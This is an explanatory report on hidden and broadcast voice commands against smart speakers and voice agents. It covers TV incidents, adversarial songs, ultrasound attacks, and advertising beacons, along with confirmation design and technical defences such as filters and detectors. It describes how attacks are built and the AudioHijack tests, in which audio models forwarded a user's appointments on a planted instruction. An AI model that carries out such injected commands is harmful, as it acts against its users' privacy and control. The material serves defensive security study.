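An older listener or someone with hearing loss would probably miss more of the faint crackle from perturbations in the range of speech. A masking threshold describes a typical healthy ear, and individual ears can be more or less sensitive than that. Noise-like commands should also be harder for these listeners to understand, because hearing loss makes it difficult to follow speech in noise even when the speech is loud enough. If so, the accuracies Lepori and Firestone reported may be too high for some of the people who depend most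 on voice assistants, such as older people who find a touchscreen difficult.

Whether a command stays hidden also depends on the listener's practice and language. Many blind people listen to their screen readers at speeds that others cannot follow, and they might understand a speeded-up command that sounds like chatter to everyone else. A command in Polish is hidden from a household only if nobody there speaks Polish. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners got about one word in eight wrong even in the unaltered sentences, which came from a business newspaper, and native speakers might have caught more.

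## Advertisements, songs and online videos as carriers

A recording can carry a command into a home that the attacker has never been near. In 2017, television broadcasts carried commands into homes at least four times, in words that anyone in the room could hear. Researchers have also hidden commands in songs, videos and calls, and advertising companies have used inaudible signals to track people through their phones.

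### The doll's house in San Diego

On 5 January 2017, the San Diego station XETV ran a story about a six-year-old girl in Texas who had reportedly ordered a doll's house and four pounds of cookies through an Amazon Echo. The anchor, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers then complained that their own devices were ordering doll's houses, according to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017). Patton was not addressing the devices, but he probably triggered them by saying the wake word and then words very close to "order me a dollhouse".

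It is doubtful that anyone bought a dollhouse. The fact-checking site Snopes looked into the story a month later and found no confirmed order. When its staff repeated the girl's question in various forms to two Alexa devices, Alexa played music or said that it did not understand. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then presented an item and a price and waited for a spoken "yes". Amazon described the same procedure. Patton may therefore have woken some speakers without causing any purchases. The original story about the girl is also uncertain, because in the log that her mother showed to reporters, Alexa appeared to have failed to find an answer. iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree* (2017) nevertheless reported that the remark had cost some viewers $160, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes that article.

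Amazon does not seem to have changed anything in response. It told XETV that owners could manage their shopping settings in the Alexa app and return accidental orders for free. The request for a "yes" was a good safeguard against Patton because he had no reason to say the word, but someone preparing a recording could include it.

### Burger King's question to Google

A month after the San Diego broadcast, Google's one-minute Super Bowl commercial activated viewers' Google Home speakers (Reisinger, 2017, *Google Home's Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity*). Google presumably did not intend this, but Burger King set out to do the same with a 15-second commercial released on 12 April 2017. An actor dressed as an employee said, "Okay, Google: What is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers and some Android phones then read aloud from the Wikipedia article on the Whopper.

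Viewers found out immediately because their speakers started talking. The answer to Burger King's question came from a Wikipedia article that anyone with an internet connection could edit, and some viewers did. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, their versions of the article's first line called the burger "cancer-causing" and listed cyanide among the ingredients.

Burger King had not consulted Google. About three hours after the commercial's release, Google Home speakers still lit up when it played but no longer answered. A person who asked the same question still got a reply, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), so Google had blocked the recording rather than the question.

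Accounts of what happened next conflict. Burger King said it altered the sound and broadcast new versions that evening during two late-night talk shows, and that these "100% triggered" the speakers. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, wrote the next day that Google had prevented the commercial from setting off speakers, and named one of the same shows. Burger King had an interest in claiming success, and neither account cites an independent test. If the company was right, a small change to the recording defeated a block that was only hours old.

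The campaign did Burger King little visible harm. The company reported that Twitter conversation about it rose 300 per cent from the day before. Burger King and its agency later won a Cannes Lion, a major advertising award, according to *South Park Pulls a Burger King* (2017).

### South Park and the alarm at seven

In the season premiere of the cartoon *South Park* on 13 September 2017, characters talked to Alexa and other assistants using the real wake words, and viewers' devices responded. *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park* (Pullen, 2017) describes reminders, alarms and shopping-list items that the episode left on Amazon Echo and Google Home devices. Moviefone's *The 'South Park' Season Premiere Set Off Viewers' Alexa and Google Home* quotes a viewer who ended up with an obscene shopping-list entry and a 7am alarm.

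Here the devices completed the actions because, unlike a purchase, setting an alarm or adding to a list did not require confirmation. Most viewers who wrote about it had heard their speakers respond during the programme. Someone who had left the television on and gone to another room might have learned of it only when the alarm rang. Pullen did not mention any later change by Amazon or Google.

### Television in 2025 and 2026

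Television still wakes voice assistants. In 2018, a basketball commercial containing "Hey Siri" set off HomePods, Apple's smart speakers, which AppleInsider notes also respond to people other than their owners. In February 2025, a user of Apple's support forum complained that a drug advertisement did the same (phxpaul10, 2025, *Siri on HomePod activates anytime a Farxiga commercial is on the television*). According to one reply, the speaker may have been reacting to the phrase "serious side effects". That is plausible, since Apple's engineers gave "Hey Seriously" as an example of a false match. But this is one household's report, and another user regularly had the same commercial on without any trouble.

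Sound can also be edited so that people recognise a word but their devices do not, which is the reverse of a hidden command. Viewers who examined the sound of Apple's annual developers' keynote in June 2026 found gaps at 3, 4, 5 and 6 kHz whenever a speaker said "Siri". MacRumors' *Apple Cut Frequencies in WWDC Keynote to Prevent Siri Activations* (2026) infers that Apple removed these frequencies to keep viewers' devices from waking. People can still understand the name because speech contains more cues than they need, but the detector loses part of the pattern it uses for recognition.

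A hobbyist had tried the same thing with Alexa in 2018. Fortune (2018) reports that he filtered a band of high frequencies out of a recording of the wake word, and his Echo did not wake even when it was right beside the loudspeakers. It is less clear how well Apple's version worked, and Notebookcheck reports that viewers had doubts. If MacRumors is right about the purpose, then nine years after the Burger King commercial, Apple did not trust its devices to ignore a presenter on a screen.

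### Commands inside songs

The television cases show that a broadcast can make a device act. CommanderSong, which Xuejing Yuan and colleagues presented in 2018, tests whether a broadcast can do so while people hear only music. The team computed perturbations that made Kaldi, the open-source recogniser, transcribe a chosen command from a song. According to Kingsley's summary in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* (2026), Kaldi recognised the commands in all of more than 200 tracks when the team fed them in as files, and the success rate was up to 96 per cent when a loudspeaker played the songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone.

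In that test, the researchers used the iPhone only to record the song, then gave the recording to Kaldi. The 96 per cent therefore measures how well the perturbation survived being played through the air, not whether Siri would have obeyed. Some of the songs, including ones that carried "open the door" and "good night", also worked on the commercial recogniser iFLYTEK.

In two further tests, which came closer to real media, the team recovered "open the door" from a YouTube video played through a loudspeaker and from a simulated FM radio broadcast. Online video services compress uploaded sound and radio adds noise, either of which can destroy a perturbation. CommanderSong's perturbations survived, but in the YouTube test only up to half a metre from the loudspeaker. Few people keep a smart speaker that close to the television, though a phone beside a laptop is often closer.

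None of the 204 people the team recruited online identified a command in the songs. The test measured only whether listeners understood the commands, and later researchers say the attack changed the music noticeably. A listener could well have heard the distortion and blamed a bad recording.

Music can also stop an assistant from responding to its owner. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) computed background music that keeps Alexa from detecting its wake word. They did not have Amazon's detector, so they built an imitation from published descriptions and computed the music to defeat it, allowing for room effects. When they played the music near a real Alexa device, the detector's F1 score fell from 92.5 to 11 per cent. The F1 score accounts for both missed wake words and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

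The owner would notice that the assistant had stopped answering, but would probably assume that the music was too loud. This is a nuisance for most people, but it could be dangerous for someone who depends on a smart speaker to call for help after a fall.

### Videos, calls and a speaker's own output

Most adults cannot hear the near-ultrasound signals of Xia and colleagues, known as NUIT. UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices* describes how a video on a phone can play the signal to that phone's own microphone, or a television, laptop or car loudspeaker can play it to a different device nearby. Guenevere Chen adds that a participant in a video call could unmute and send the signal to everyone in the meeting, and it could reach a phone lying next to someone's computer. This should work only if the meeting software transmits such high frequencies.

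An attacker using NUIT can also silence the assistant's replies by making the first command turn its volume down. An iPhone has separate volume settings for Siri's replies and for media, so Siri can be silent while the video plays at full volume. The attack fails if the loudspeaker's volume is below a certain level. The commands also have to be very short. UTSA gives the limit as "77 milliseconds (or 0.77 seconds)", but these figures differ by a factor of ten, and 77 milliseconds is too short to say anything.

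*Alexa versus Alexa* describes an attack in which the Echo carries out commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker who gets it to stream a radio station can keep sending new commands for as long as the station plays. The researchers used this to control household appliances, order products and change calendar entries. Nobody needs to bring a loudspeaker into the home, and distance is not a problem because the loudspeaker and microphone are in the same device. If the house is empty, the commands do not need to be disguised.

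### SilverPush and inaudible advertising signals

SilverPush, an advertising technology firm, built a business on inaudible signals from televisions. It offered app developers code called Unique Audio Beacon. A beacon is a short pattern of very high tones, typically between 18 and 20 kHz, that identifies a particular advertisement or place. The television plays the pattern along with the advertisement, a phone in the room picks it up, and the code in the app recognises and records it. The company then knows that the phone was near a television showing that advertisement, and can treat the two devices as belonging to the same person.

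The app looks for the high tones directly, so a beacon does not need the microphone distortion that turns ultrasound into speech. A beacon is not a hidden voice command, because it involves no voice assistant and does not instruct anything to act. But it travels the same way, from a broadcast through an ordinary loudspeaker to a microphone, without the owner hearing it.

In March 2016, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the developers of 12 apps in Google's app store that appeared to contain the SilverPush code. According to Kingsley's summary of the letters, FTC staff warned that the code could use a phone's microphone in the background to log what was on a nearby television, and that developers who failed to tell users about this might be violating the FTC Act. SilverPush said that US television programmes did not contain its beacons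 at the time. The letters establish what the code could do, but not that it had tracked any American viewer.

A year later, Daniel Arp and three colleagues published a search for beacons in use. They examined SilverPush and two other companies, Shopkick and Lisnr, whose beacons could link two devices or confirm that a customer had entered a shop. They found beacons in online media and in 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities. They also identified 234 Android apps that listened for beacons in the background.

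By 2017, companies were sending inaudible signals to the public, and apps on people's phones could receive them. These beacons work only on phones with an app designed to detect them, but an attacker who uses hidden voice commands can rely on the assistant that came with the device.

### How long a secret lasts in front of an audience

A broadcast reaches many devices, but many people also hear it. In the tests of ZQ-Attack described earlier, listeners recognised the hidden command 3.68 per cent of the time. Suppose that each listener to a broadcast has this chance, q, and that the listeners are independent. The chance that at least one of n listeners recognises the command is

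1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because all n of them must fail for the command to stay secret. For 100 listeners this gives

1 − 0.9632¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

If a sound fools an individual 96 times out of 100, at least one person in a group of a hundred would almost certainly recognise it. Nineteen listeners are enough for an even chance, and in a family of four the chance is about 14 per cent.

But the listeners are not independent, because they all hear the same recording. The 3.68 per cent is an average over several commands, and some may have been much easier to make out than others. In an extreme case, listeners would recognise one command in ten 36.8 per cent of the time and never recognise the other nine, which still averages 3.68 per cent. If an attacker broadcast one of those ten at random to 100 people, the chance that someone would recognise it would be only about 10 per cent, because nobody would recognise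 the other nine. An attacker who first tested the commands on a few volunteers could discard the recognisable one.

Once one viewer posts the clip with the hidden words in a caption, the caption will lead thousands of others to hear them. Experts will also still be able to examine the recording.

The figure also comes from attentive listeners, while most of a television audience is only half listening. If only one viewer in twenty paid that much attention (a made-up share), the chance that at least one of 100 viewers would recognise the command would fall from 98 to 17 per cent. With 1,000 viewers, it would be 84 per cent. To keep that chance at or below 50 per cent among a million independent listeners, each listener's chance of recognising the command would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Inattention alone therefore cannot keep a command secret from a large audience. A command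 that nobody can make out, such as one in true ultrasound, can stay secret from an audience of any size.

Even then, the devices' responses may reveal the command. Viewers of the Burger King commercial and *South Park* posted about their speakers within hours. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a Parks Associates finding that half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display. If a broadcast reached a million internet households and only one device in a thousand obeyed, about 500 devices would still respond. Some owners would see a light, hear a reply or find a strange entry in their history, and their complaints would all identify the same minute of the same programme.

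A mass broadcast suits an attacker who does not mind being discovered afterwards, such as a prankster or an advertiser, but it would be a poor way to spy on people for months. Devices act within seconds, while Google took about three hours to block a commercial with an undisguised command.

A file made for one person has a much smaller audience. An attacker who knows the device and the room can also use a quieter perturbation. If the target uploads a recording to a voice agent and asks for a summary, there may be no listener who could recognise the command.

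### Has anyone done this outside research?

There is no confirmed case of a malicious attack with hidden audio outside research. Morris called such attacks "strictly an academic exercise" in *Undetectable Commands for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa Raise Serious Security Risks* (2018). The security company Sophos wrote in its report on SurfingAttack that it knew of no real-world attacks of this kind on voice assistants. Kingsley reached the same conclusion in 2026 and named advertising as the only documented use. She doubts the Light Commands researchers' statement that they had seen no sign of malicious use, but gives no evidence against it.

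These reports come from journalists, a company and a newsletter writer, and none describes a systematic search. Nicholas Carlini told reporters in 2018 that he assumed malicious people were already paying others to do what he did. No case has become known in the eight years since, which is some evidence against his assumption.

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence for kinds of attack that people would be likely to notice. If each attack has an independent chance d of being discovered and publicly reported, the chance that N attacks all go unreported is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 90 per cent for a mass broadcast, the chance that three such attacks all go unreported is one in a thousand. If d is 1 per cent for an attack on a single person, the chance that 50 attacks all go unreported is about 60 per cent. Both values of d are guesses, but the difference between them is realistic. The lack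 of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has successfully attacked a large television audience with hidden audio, but weak evidence that nobody has successfully attacked individuals.

A victim of a targeted attack has little to report, since an unlocked door or an odd message has more ordinary explanations. To the extent that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, it also misses attacks that nobody notices, because journalists can't write about them.

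There is also reason to expect few attacks. A thief who wants access to people's accounts can send a fake email to thousands of them at almost no cost, and the email doesn't depend on room acoustics as a hidden command does. This may change as voice agents gain access to email and payments, because one successful command would then be worth more.

Arp and his colleagues found advertising beacons by searching for them in shops, online media and apps. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search for hidden voice commands. Amazon, Apple and Google are in the best position to carry one out, because the same command arriving from hundreds of accounts in the same second would stand out in their records, although a single command to one speaker would not.

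## Replies, lights and confirmation requests as warnings

A person who misses a hidden command may still notice the assistant's response, such as a spoken reply, a light, a confirmation request, a notification or a log entry. But in a 2018 case that involved no attacker, a couple in Portland, Oregon, noticed none of these signs while their Amazon Echo sent a recording of them to someone else.

Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her*, quotes Amazon's explanation that the Echo mistook a word in the couple's conversation for "Alexa" and took what followed as a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether the name was right and heard "right" in the background talk. According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*,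 the couple found out only when the recipient, one of the husband's employees, phoned and told them to unplug their devices. They had one in every room, so the one that spoke may have been out of earshot, but Amazon's statement neither confirms nor rules this out.

### The spoken reply

A reply can tell the user exactly what happened, but it usually comes too late to stop an action that needed no confirmation. For example, when Siri says that the front door is open, the listener learns what to fix only after the door has opened.

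A spoken reply also works as a warning only if someone is in the room and the volume is high enough to hear. An attacker can turn the volume down, as NUIT does with its first command. A deaf user may get no warning from speech at any volume.

Sometimes the action is more noticeable than the reply. In 2016 an NPR radio story about the Echo included some sample commands, and WHYY reports that a few listeners' devices carried them out, playing an NPR newscast and resetting a listener's thermostat. Anyone in the room would have heard the newscast, but a change in temperature can take an hour to notice, and few people would attribute it to the radio.

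### Lights that come on and people who do not look

The light comes on when the speaker detects its wake word, before it replies, even if the volume is turned down. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put seven smart speakers in a cabinet, played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, and filmed the lights to find activations when nobody had said the wake word. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

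The Amazon and Google speakers keep a log that the owner can read, and their lights matched that log in 96.4 to 99.3 per cent of these accidental activations. Four activations lit up a speaker but never appeared in the log, and in three of those cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. One activation appeared in the log without a light. The lights were therefore dependable, at least when a camera watched them continuously.

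People do look away. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people notice the small light beside a laptop's webcam. They told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent at least ten minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video, and then filled in a paper test in front of the same laptop. During each of the two tasks, the webcam and its blue light came on for ten seconds. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and then had people pick what had happened from a list.

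In a second experiment, 81 people watched the video, and some of them also saw a large red camera symbol. It flashed across the screen for three seconds, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking.

| Indicator | Task | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked it from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 98 people | On the computer | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| Light, same 98 people | On paper | 0% | 5.1% |
| Light, 37 people | Video | 16.2% | 40.5% |
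| Light, same 37 people | On paper | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Light and red symbol, 44 people | Video | 65.9% | 93.2% |
| Light and red symbol, same 44 people | On paper | 40.9% | 59.1% |

The webcam recordings support the answers in the first experiment. The person looked towards the camera in 49 per cent of the recordings from the computer task, always within the first four seconds. Everyone did the paper task second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, but Portnoff and colleagues found no sign of this for the ordinary light.

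The paper task is the better comparison for a smart speaker, because the speaker's owner is usually looking at something else. A speaker across the room is also further away than a laptop on the desk. But its light may be larger and would stand out in a dark room, so the 5 per cent figure is only a rough guide.

The red symbol drew far more attention but did not improve understanding. Of the people who saw it during the video, 25 per cent reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38 per cent of those who had only the light, a difference that could be due to chance. Some remembered red arrows or shapes, so they had noticed the symbol without understanding it, as people can with hidden commands.

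People also explain such signals away. In an online survey of 492 webcam owners by the same team, 19 said their light had come on when they were not using the camera. Eighteen of them thought this was normal or somebody's mistake. The other person's computer was infected with ransomware, which had turned the camera on to frighten them.

The light may not show when the microphone is on. Consumer Reports found that the lights on many webcams stay dark when only the microphone is active. Android 12 phones show a coloured dot at the top of the screen. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) examined this indicator. Nobody will see the dot on a phone that is face down or in a pocket.

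### Why false alarms make the light less useful

Smart speakers wake by accident often enough that owners have good reason to ignore an unexpected light. Dubois and colleagues recorded up to 0.95 accidental activations per hour of television. Most were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports hundreds of accidental triggers across 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and comes with a published collection of more than 1,000 confirmed trigger sounds. Both studies date from 2020, and newer wake-word detectors may make fewer mistakes.

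An owner can investigate by replaying the programme, but the result will often be inconclusive. When Dubois and colleagues replayed the passages that had woken a speaker, most of the passages woke it in less than a quarter of the rounds. If the speaker does not light up the second time, the owner cannot tell whether the first activation was an accident or was caused by a command from somewhere else.

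### Notifications and the activity log

A phone notification can reach the owner when nobody is home, and it stays on the screen until someone dismisses it. Google includes security notifications among its defences against prompt injection, according to VPNCentral's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw*. But a notification that an email has been sent comes too late to stop it. It may also reach the wrong person, because a shared speaker's notifications go to the account holder, who may be at work while someone else is in the kitchen with the speaker. People who silence their phones at night won't see an overnight notification until morning.

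The activity log gives the most detail, but owners usually notice it last. The Ambient's *How Big Tech use smart speaker recordings* explains that Alexa users can review their recordings in the app or on the web, or say "Alexa, tell me what you heard" to have the latest request read back. The recording can reveal more than the transcript. If the transcript is "open the front door" but the recording contains only a pop song, the owner has good reason to suspect a perturbation.

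Few smart-speaker owners review the recordings of what they say to their devices. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about randomly chosen recordings from their own devices. Almost half had not known that the company kept the recordings and that they could review them. Only a quarter said they had ever reviewed any. YouGov found that only about 41 per cent of smart-speaker owners knew they could access their recordings.

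Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) conclude in *Alexa, Are You Listening?* that people rarely use privacy controls on smart speakers because the controls do not fit their needs. A Vice article on the same study, *People who buy smart speakers have given up on privacy, researchers find*, reports that some owners did use the log, but to spy on housesitters and babysitters. People will evidently read a log when they already suspect someone, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to revealing one.

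A hidden command would also be hard to spot in a device's log because it would look much like an ordinary error. When Mozilla looked at users' logs, 11 per cent of Alexa's entries and 17 per cent of Google Home's were misunderstood requests or conversations mistaken for commands. The two devices record errors differently, so these figures can't be compared fairly. At Alexa's rate, a household that speaks to it ten times a day would collect about 400 such entries a year.

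### When the assistant asks first

Of these signals, only a confirmation request can prevent the action. It also works in an empty house, as long as the assistant does nothing when nobody answers.

The AudioHijack tests include some evidence of how much this helps. Voxtral-Mini, the model that often asked before sending email, forwarded the user's appointments to the attacker in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent for Ultravox and 83 per cent for Phi-4-Multimodal. Chen and colleagues break the 59 per cent down into three parts:

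0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

Voxtral-Mini called the tools in 63 per cent of trials. Of those calls, 97 per cent had the correct format, and 96 per cent of the correctly formatted calls worked as the attacker intended. Nearly all the failed attacks were therefore trials in which the model made no call. When the planted instruction was in ordinary language, the same model carried out an unwanted web search in 91 per cent of trials and an unwanted download in 89 per cent. It was apparently cautious about sending email, but not about using tools in general.

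Chen and colleagues call this "modest resistance", which seems fair. The model tended to ask for confirmation, but the attack still succeeded more often than not. An application that blocked every email until the user approved it would not depend on the model to ask. The tests also had no real users, so they don't measure how many people would have said yes.

The Portland couple's Echo asked two questions aloud and mistook background talk for the answers. Spoken questions still protect well against accidents, because several unlikely mistakes have to happen in a row. If each of the four mistakes in Amazon's account had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance (an invented figure), all four would occur together once in 100 million conversations. With speakers in millions of homes, that would happen occasionally, but very rarely to any one owner.

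An attacker is a different matter, since a prepared recording can include the "yes", as with Alexa's purchase confirmations. If the command and the answer each work 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both work in

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81 per cent of attempts. The spoken question has cost the attacker very little. Even a real answer from the real user may not be enough: the security company SafeBreach found that a Gemini user's spoken "yes" could answer a question the user had never heard, a flaw that Google had fixed by November 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026).

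### What a useful confirmation needs

A confirmation question has to name the action. In Portland, the two questions that Amazon described asked about the recipient but didn't mention that Alexa was about to send a recording of the room. "Shall I continue?" would be even worse. A useful question would be "Send this week's appointments to an address that is not in your contacts?" The application should take those details from the action awaiting approval. If the model writes the question, an attacker who controls the model's reply may be able to control the question too.

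The question and the answer also have to use a channel that the attacker does not control. Someone who can play sounds in the room can imitate a "yes" and may be able to drown out the question. An attacker who can only play sounds cannot press a button on the speaker or put a finger on a phone's fingerprint reader. But some voice agents can operate a phone's screen and might press an on-screen button themselves, so the user has to give approval somewhere the agent cannot reach. A spoken code is better than "yes" because the attacker has to know it, though anyone who has been in the room may have overheard it.

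Finally, the assistant has to ask before any step that the user cannot undo. It can set an alarm or add milk to a shopping list without asking, since the user can delete either one later, but it cannot take back an email, a payment or the user's location once someone else has received it. In the AudioHijack example, the agent should ask after looking up the appointments and before sending them.

Confirmation requests would stop working as warnings if a device made them for every command. Portnoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which badly designed warnings annoyed people and taught them to ignore such warnings. Someone who has to approve every change to the lights will soon approve a payment without listening to the question.

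### Hands-free use and disability

People buy voice assistants partly to use them hands-free, so having to press a button to confirm a request makes them less convenient. For most requests, the loss would be small. Mozilla found that the most common uses were playing music, hands-free searches and controlling connected devices in the home. Music and searches hardly ever need confirmation. Only some connected devices do, because unlocking a front door is much riskier than turning on a lamp.

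Confirmation requests are harder to use while driving, because a driver should not be reading a prompt on a phone. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes the Gemini flaw as especially concerning in hands-free use because drivers rely heavily on what they hear. An assistant in a car could hold a payment or a document until the driver has parked, but it could not reasonably hold a message saying the driver will be late.

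No single type of warning works for everyone. A blind user may not see a light or a silent on-screen prompt and needs speech or vibration, while a deaf user needs a light, text or vibration. Portnoff and colleagues point out that an audible alert also fails when people mute their computers or leave headphones plugged in. Someone who cannot use their hands may depend on the assistant, and a rule requiring a button press or fingerprint would in effect switch the feature off for them.

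It would make more sense to let users choose the second channel when they set up the assistant. A blind user might hear the question through an earphone and answer with a button. Someone who cannot press a button might use the switch or eye tracker that already operates their computer, or answer through a headset microphone, which picks up sounds played in the room less easily than a speaker on a shelf does. All of these options carry some risk, and the webcam experiments tested only visual indicators, so they reveal little about how well the options would work. Emergency calls should probably need no confirmation. A false call wastes the operator's time, but a person who has fallen may be unable to reach the button.

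## Technical defences and their costs

People cannot object to a command they do not hear, so the device has to catch it. Engineers can try to stop hidden commands at the microphone, in the recorded signal or inside the model, or by checking where the sound came from. Each method works against only some kinds of command and has drawbacks, such as extra parts, slower answers or refusals of genuine requests.

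### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

The most direct remedy for ultrasonic commands is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017, citing the iPhone 6 Plus, which had resisted their attack well. For existing microphones, they proposed a circuit that detects the ultrasonic signal before the filter removes it and cancels the command it has produced. This should not affect normal speech, because it has no matching ultrasonic signal. Roy and colleagues, who built the long-range LipRead attack, write that an extra microphone for ultrasound would be enough to detect one.

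Only manufacturers can make these changes, but users can wear earphones, as Guenevere Chen advises in UTSA's account of NUIT. The sound from earphones is too quiet to reach the microphone. This protects a phone from commands in a video playing on that phone, but not from commands played by a television across the room.

Owners could also cover the microphone with a filter. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, describe a small 3D-printed resin part that needs no power and no change to the device. It contains tiny cavities, each of which absorbs sound near one frequency:

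f = v ÷ 4(h + r)

v is the speed of sound (343 metres per second), h is the depth of the cavity and r is the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kHz, h and r must add up to about 3.4 millimetres. A single cavity absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues placed three cavities a tenth of a millimetre apart, close enough to interact, and covered the whole range with a part smaller than a cubic centimetre.

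The part also contains a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, which disrupts the fine pattern of a perturbation but mostly leaves speech recognisable. Its opaque resin blocks lasers. In tests on nine devices, the part stopped all the inaudible and adversarial attacks tried, at the distances where earlier research had found them to work. The protection against perturbations is probably the least durable, because an attacker who knew the shape of the channel could account for its effect when computing the perturbation, as attackers already do with the echo of a room.

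### The trace that ultrasonic speech leaves

LipRead also includes a defence that needs only new software. When the microphone turns ultrasound into a command v, it adds the distortion v², and part of that distortion falls below 50 Hz, where human voices produce almost no sound.

A voice consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, for example 120, 240 and 360 Hz, each spread over a band about 20 Hz wide. The squared term creates tones at the differences between frequencies. Two frequencies in the same band differ by at most 20 Hz, so every band in the voice adds energy below 20 Hz.

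Detecting low-frequency energy was not enough, because fans, air conditioners and wind produce it too. Roy and colleagues therefore checked whether the low-frequency sound grew louder and softer in step with the voice, which a fan's hum would not do. They also used the shape of the recorded wave, because v² is never negative and so pushes the wave's peaks towards the positive side.

An attacker can try to hide the trace by adding low-frequency noise, but the noise looks suspicious. To cancel the trace with an opposite signal, the attacker would need to know exactly how the room changes both sounds on their way to the microphone. The team compared 4,000 distorted versions of attack signals with 450 words spoken by people. Some attack signals were close to the spoken words until the team also compared the shape of the waves.

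Roy and colleagues tested the detector on five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. Overall, it caught 98 per cent of the attacks (its recall), and 97 per cent of its alarms were for real attacks (its precision). In very loud background noise, it still missed almost no attacks but gave more false alarms.

The researchers had also tried comparing how loud a sound was at microphones about seven centimetres apart, because ultrasound fades faster than speech. This worked until they aimed two beams at the device from opposite sides. They do not prove that their final method cannot be beaten in a similar way.

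It is also unclear how well the detector would work on other products. The recordings came from one phone model and some common microphone chips, and Ning and colleagues argue that detectors of this kind transfer poorly between microphones. Outside developers cannot easily test this, because many smart speakers do not give them access to the audio. The detector relies on a trace that comes from the squared term, so it would probably miss commands sent by laser or perturbations in ordinary sound.

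### Removing what people cannot hear

Auditory masking hides a perturbation in parts of the sound that people do not hear, and a recogniser can do without most of them. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) calculate the masking threshold of each incoming recording and delete whatever falls below it. They also remove frequencies outside roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, the main range of speech, and train Kaldi on the filtered sound. Schönherr had earlier led the team that used the same thresholds to hide commands.

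The filter deletes a component of the sound if

S ≤ H + Φ

where S is its level, H is the masking threshold and Φ is a setting. When Φ is 0, the filter removes only what people should be unable to hear. If H is 40 decibels and Φ is 6, it removes everything up to 46 decibels, including some sound that people would hear.

Eisenhofer and colleagues aim to make attacks audible rather than prevent them all, since an attacker who controls the sound can always play the spoken command itself. In their test, the attacker knew everything about the system and could add unlimited noise. The attacks still worked, but they contained an average of 24.33 decibels of added noise, and a listening test with 355 people confirmed that they were easy to tell from ordinary recordings. With very aggressive filtering, the researchers found no successful attack, but the recogniser became worse at understanding normal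 speech.

Making the attack audible helps only if somebody is listening and treats the noise as a warning, and people have good reason to ignore a crackle. It does not help if a voice agent fetches a recording from a web page by itself.

### Comparing two transcripts

A small distortion can destroy a perturbation while leaving the spoken words intact. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after distorting it. They raise an alarm if the difference between the transcripts exceeds a threshold:

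difference = edits needed to turn one transcript into the other ÷ length of the longer one

Turning "open the door" into "open the floor" takes two edits, and the longer phrase has 14 characters, so the difference is about 0.14. In one attack example, the recogniser produced "hey google" before the distortion and "this is no place for you", the speaker's actual words, after it.

Researchers tested a detector with five kinds of distortion, using 100 recordings for each attack. It classified 95 to 100 per cent of recordings correctly when the perturbations were designed to produce a particular phrase, even if they were made with Qin and colleagues' method to work when played aloud in a room. It classified 83 to 92 per cent correctly when the perturbations only garbled the transcript.

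The extra transcription adds most of the delay. DeepSpeech took about 2.5 seconds to transcribe each recording on the researchers' processor, while the distortions took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds. Running both transcriptions at once avoids most of the delay but needs about twice the computing power.

A detector can do well in such tests and still fail once attackers know about it. An earlier detector transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript, and later researchers fooled it every time. Hussain and colleagues therefore attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They found simple compression and filtering easier to get round than two methods that reduce the recording to a compact description of speech and rebuild the sound from it. A perturbation survives those two methods only if it changes the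 description itself, which is hard to do without adding clearly audible noise.

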